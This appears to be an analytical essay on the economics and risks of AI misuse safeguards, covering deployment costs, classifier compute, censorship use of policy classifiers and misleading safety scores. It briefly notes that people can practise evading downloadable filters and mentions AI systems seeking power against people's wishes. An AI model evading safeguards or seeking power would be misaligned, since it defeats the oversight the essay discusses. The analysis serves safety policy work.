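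A bank that moved from Anthropic to OpenAI would still pay for the development of advanced AI. If it moved to an open-weight model on its own servers, less money might reach the developer, but no provider could monitor for stolen passwords or cut off a thief. When Anthropic began introducing its system in November, it arranged to receive an alert whenever the software found a problem, although it can't open the underlying data. So the demand might well have gone to a less guarded model, in which case the safeguard reduced risk without adding much to total spending.

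This reply is weaker for work that no existing product could handle. If a firm would otherwise have kept people doing the job, its spending adds to the total spent on AI.

Suppose, as an invented example, that safeguards bring in customers worth 5% of a provider's income, and that three in five of them would otherwise have paid a competitor. Then only 2% of the provider's income is new to the industry. If spending on training also rose by 2% across the industry, developers would reach a given performance 6 to 11 days sooner. This suggests that safeguards would have to open up a very large market to speed up progress by months.

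Income from safeguards would go to frontier developers, who already spend the most. Pilz and colleagues expect those who spend the most on computing to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and to stay ahead even as older abilities spread. Cottier thought it could be good to help more responsible developers keep their lead, preferably without making powerful AI arrive sooner. Income from safeguards could help a provider that takes misuse seriously keep its lead, but it could also make powerful AI arrive sooner by paying for that provider's next model.

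The free tools in Cottier's proposal have a much weaker link to development budgets. Suppose a guard model helps the tutoring firm win a contract with a school. If the firm runs downloaded weights, the model's developer may get nothing from the sale. The firm's hosting company earns a little more, and so does the maker of its chips. The developer benefits only if the firm pays for a hosted version, as it could with Alibaba's Qwen.

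### What it costs to deploy a model

Cottier's own research gave a reason not to concentrate on deployment. In 2022 he estimated the cost of the "largest viable deployment" of a GPT-3-like model, meaning the biggest use that at least one organisation could manage and would find worth the money. In his two cases, producing as much text as 1% of all tweets for a year would cost about $160,000 in computing power, and helping a million programmers for a year would cost about $2 million.

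After adjusting for other evidence, Cottier estimated that the largest viable deployment would cost $2.6 million, or 20% of the cost of developing such a model, with a 90% interval of 10% to 68%. He recommended acting mainly at the development stage because far more organisations could afford to run a model than to develop one.

In February 2023, Cottier corrected the estimate. He had greatly underestimated how widely people would use the most successful models, and now thought that deploying them took much more computing in total than developing them. Facebook, for example, had devoted about 70% of the power capacity of its AI systems to running models, 20% to training them and 10% to experiments. On those figures, deployment takes more than twice as much power as development, rather than a fifth as much, as first estimated. Google also used about three fifths of its machine-learning energy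 to run models. Power isn't a perfect measure of computation, but that can't explain such a large difference from the original estimate.

After the correction, Cottier still thought development was the better place to act. A developer has to pay for a training run up front and gets nothing useful from half of one, while a deployer can start with a few users and grow, so the cost of development remains a greater barrier than the cost of deployment. Cottier also thought that spreading the means to develop models speeds up AI more than spreading the means to run them. He attributed much of the greatest danger to AI systems that seek power against people's wishes, which controls on misuse would do less to prevent.

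The correction makes action at the deployment stage look more promising for services with millions of users. These services need so much computing power that only a few companies can host them. Regulators can find companies that large, and safeguards there cover a lot of use at once. Running a model on a small scale is still cheap. Cottier estimated that renting enough computing power to generate 150 million words a day would cost $240, and a fraudster needs far fewer words. Acting at the deployment stage therefore works better for making large services safer than for stopping a determined individual.

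Running models takes a lot of computing power, so safeguards can also slow development a little by using chips that could have trained models. A provider might divide 100 units of computing power as Facebook did, with 20 for training. If screening increased the computing power needed to run its models by 23.7%, as Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers did, screening would use about 17 units, nearly as much as training. Screening would use less than one unit if the increase were roughly 1%, as Anthropic reports for its latest system. The provider could buy more chips instead, but that would cost money.

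### Risks that have nothing to do with capabilities

When anyone can download a filter, the people it should stop can study it too and practise getting past it in private.

A government could also use a filter for censorship. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard to apply whatever policy the developer supplies, so an official could replace a rule against threats with a rule against criticism of the president. The official could also edit the policy at any time to keep up with new slang for a forbidden protest.

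Smaller-scale censorship may be more common. A school board could ask the tutoring firm to block every question about a book it has removed from the library. The firm could do this in an afternoon by adding a paragraph to its policy, and pupils might never learn of the rule.

The additional risk depends on what a censor already has. A state with thousands of censors and years of labelled posts gains little from a free classifier, and any good general model can apply a written rule to some extent. The tool helps most where money and expertise are scarce, whether in a small ministry or a six-person firm. The computing power it needs is also an obstacle, although a censor could first run a filter that needs less, as OpenAI does. It's hard to see how a developer could allow every legitimate policy but prevent censorship, because the same software can detect bullying or dissent depending on the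 policy it is given.

A more ordinary danger is that a deployer may trust a safeguard because of a good test score that means very little. In the test by Wang and colleagues on records of agents' actions, 52.7% of the records were unsafe. A program that labeled every record unsafe would get an F1 score of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested. One model correctly cleared 97% of the harmless records but scored only 0.702, because F1 does not directly count harmless records that are correctly cleared.

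A model can look safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, one of the tests in the same study, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and its main score doesn't depend on whether the agent refused. An agent that tries to commit fraud but can't work out how to use the software therefore gets a good safety score. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best score of the 18 models compared, but when it judged other agents' records, it correctly cleared only 4% of the harmless ones. If a deployer replaced it with a more capable model, that apparent safety could disappear.

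Misplaced trust can cancel out a real improvement. Suppose a filter halves the number of harmful answers the tutor gives per thousand pupils. If the firm then feels safe enough to take on three times as many pupils, the total number of harmful answers rises by half. The firm might also stop reading samples of conversations or give its essay-marking agent access to more files. The expansion could still be worthwhile, because more pupils get help with their maths, but the firm should know how well the filter works before it decides.

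Large providers face the same temptation when they decide what to release. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, although only Fable is open to everyone. Fable's safeguards let far more people benefit from a powerful model, which is much of their purpose. But the wider release would also give anyone who finds a reliable way past those safeguards much of what Anthropic meant to reserve for trusted users.

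Whether good classifiers add risk depends on what Anthropic would have done without them. If it would have kept the model restricted, the classifiers made a riskier release possible. If competition would have pushed it to release the model anyway, they made that release safer. Outsiders can't tell which is true, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to believe it would have released the model anyway.

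Weak evidence can also make a release seem safer than it is. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one version of a social bias test as a measure of safety. That version mostly checks whether a model understands a clearly worded question. Scores on it had a correlation of 0.77 with general ability, so a more capable model would probably have scored better even if nobody had worked on bias.

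Safeguards do the least to justify releasing a model when its weights are open. A developer can present a powerful open-weight model and an accompanying guard model as a protected system, but anyone can delete the guard model. The developer should therefore judge the danger of the release by what the model can do without it.
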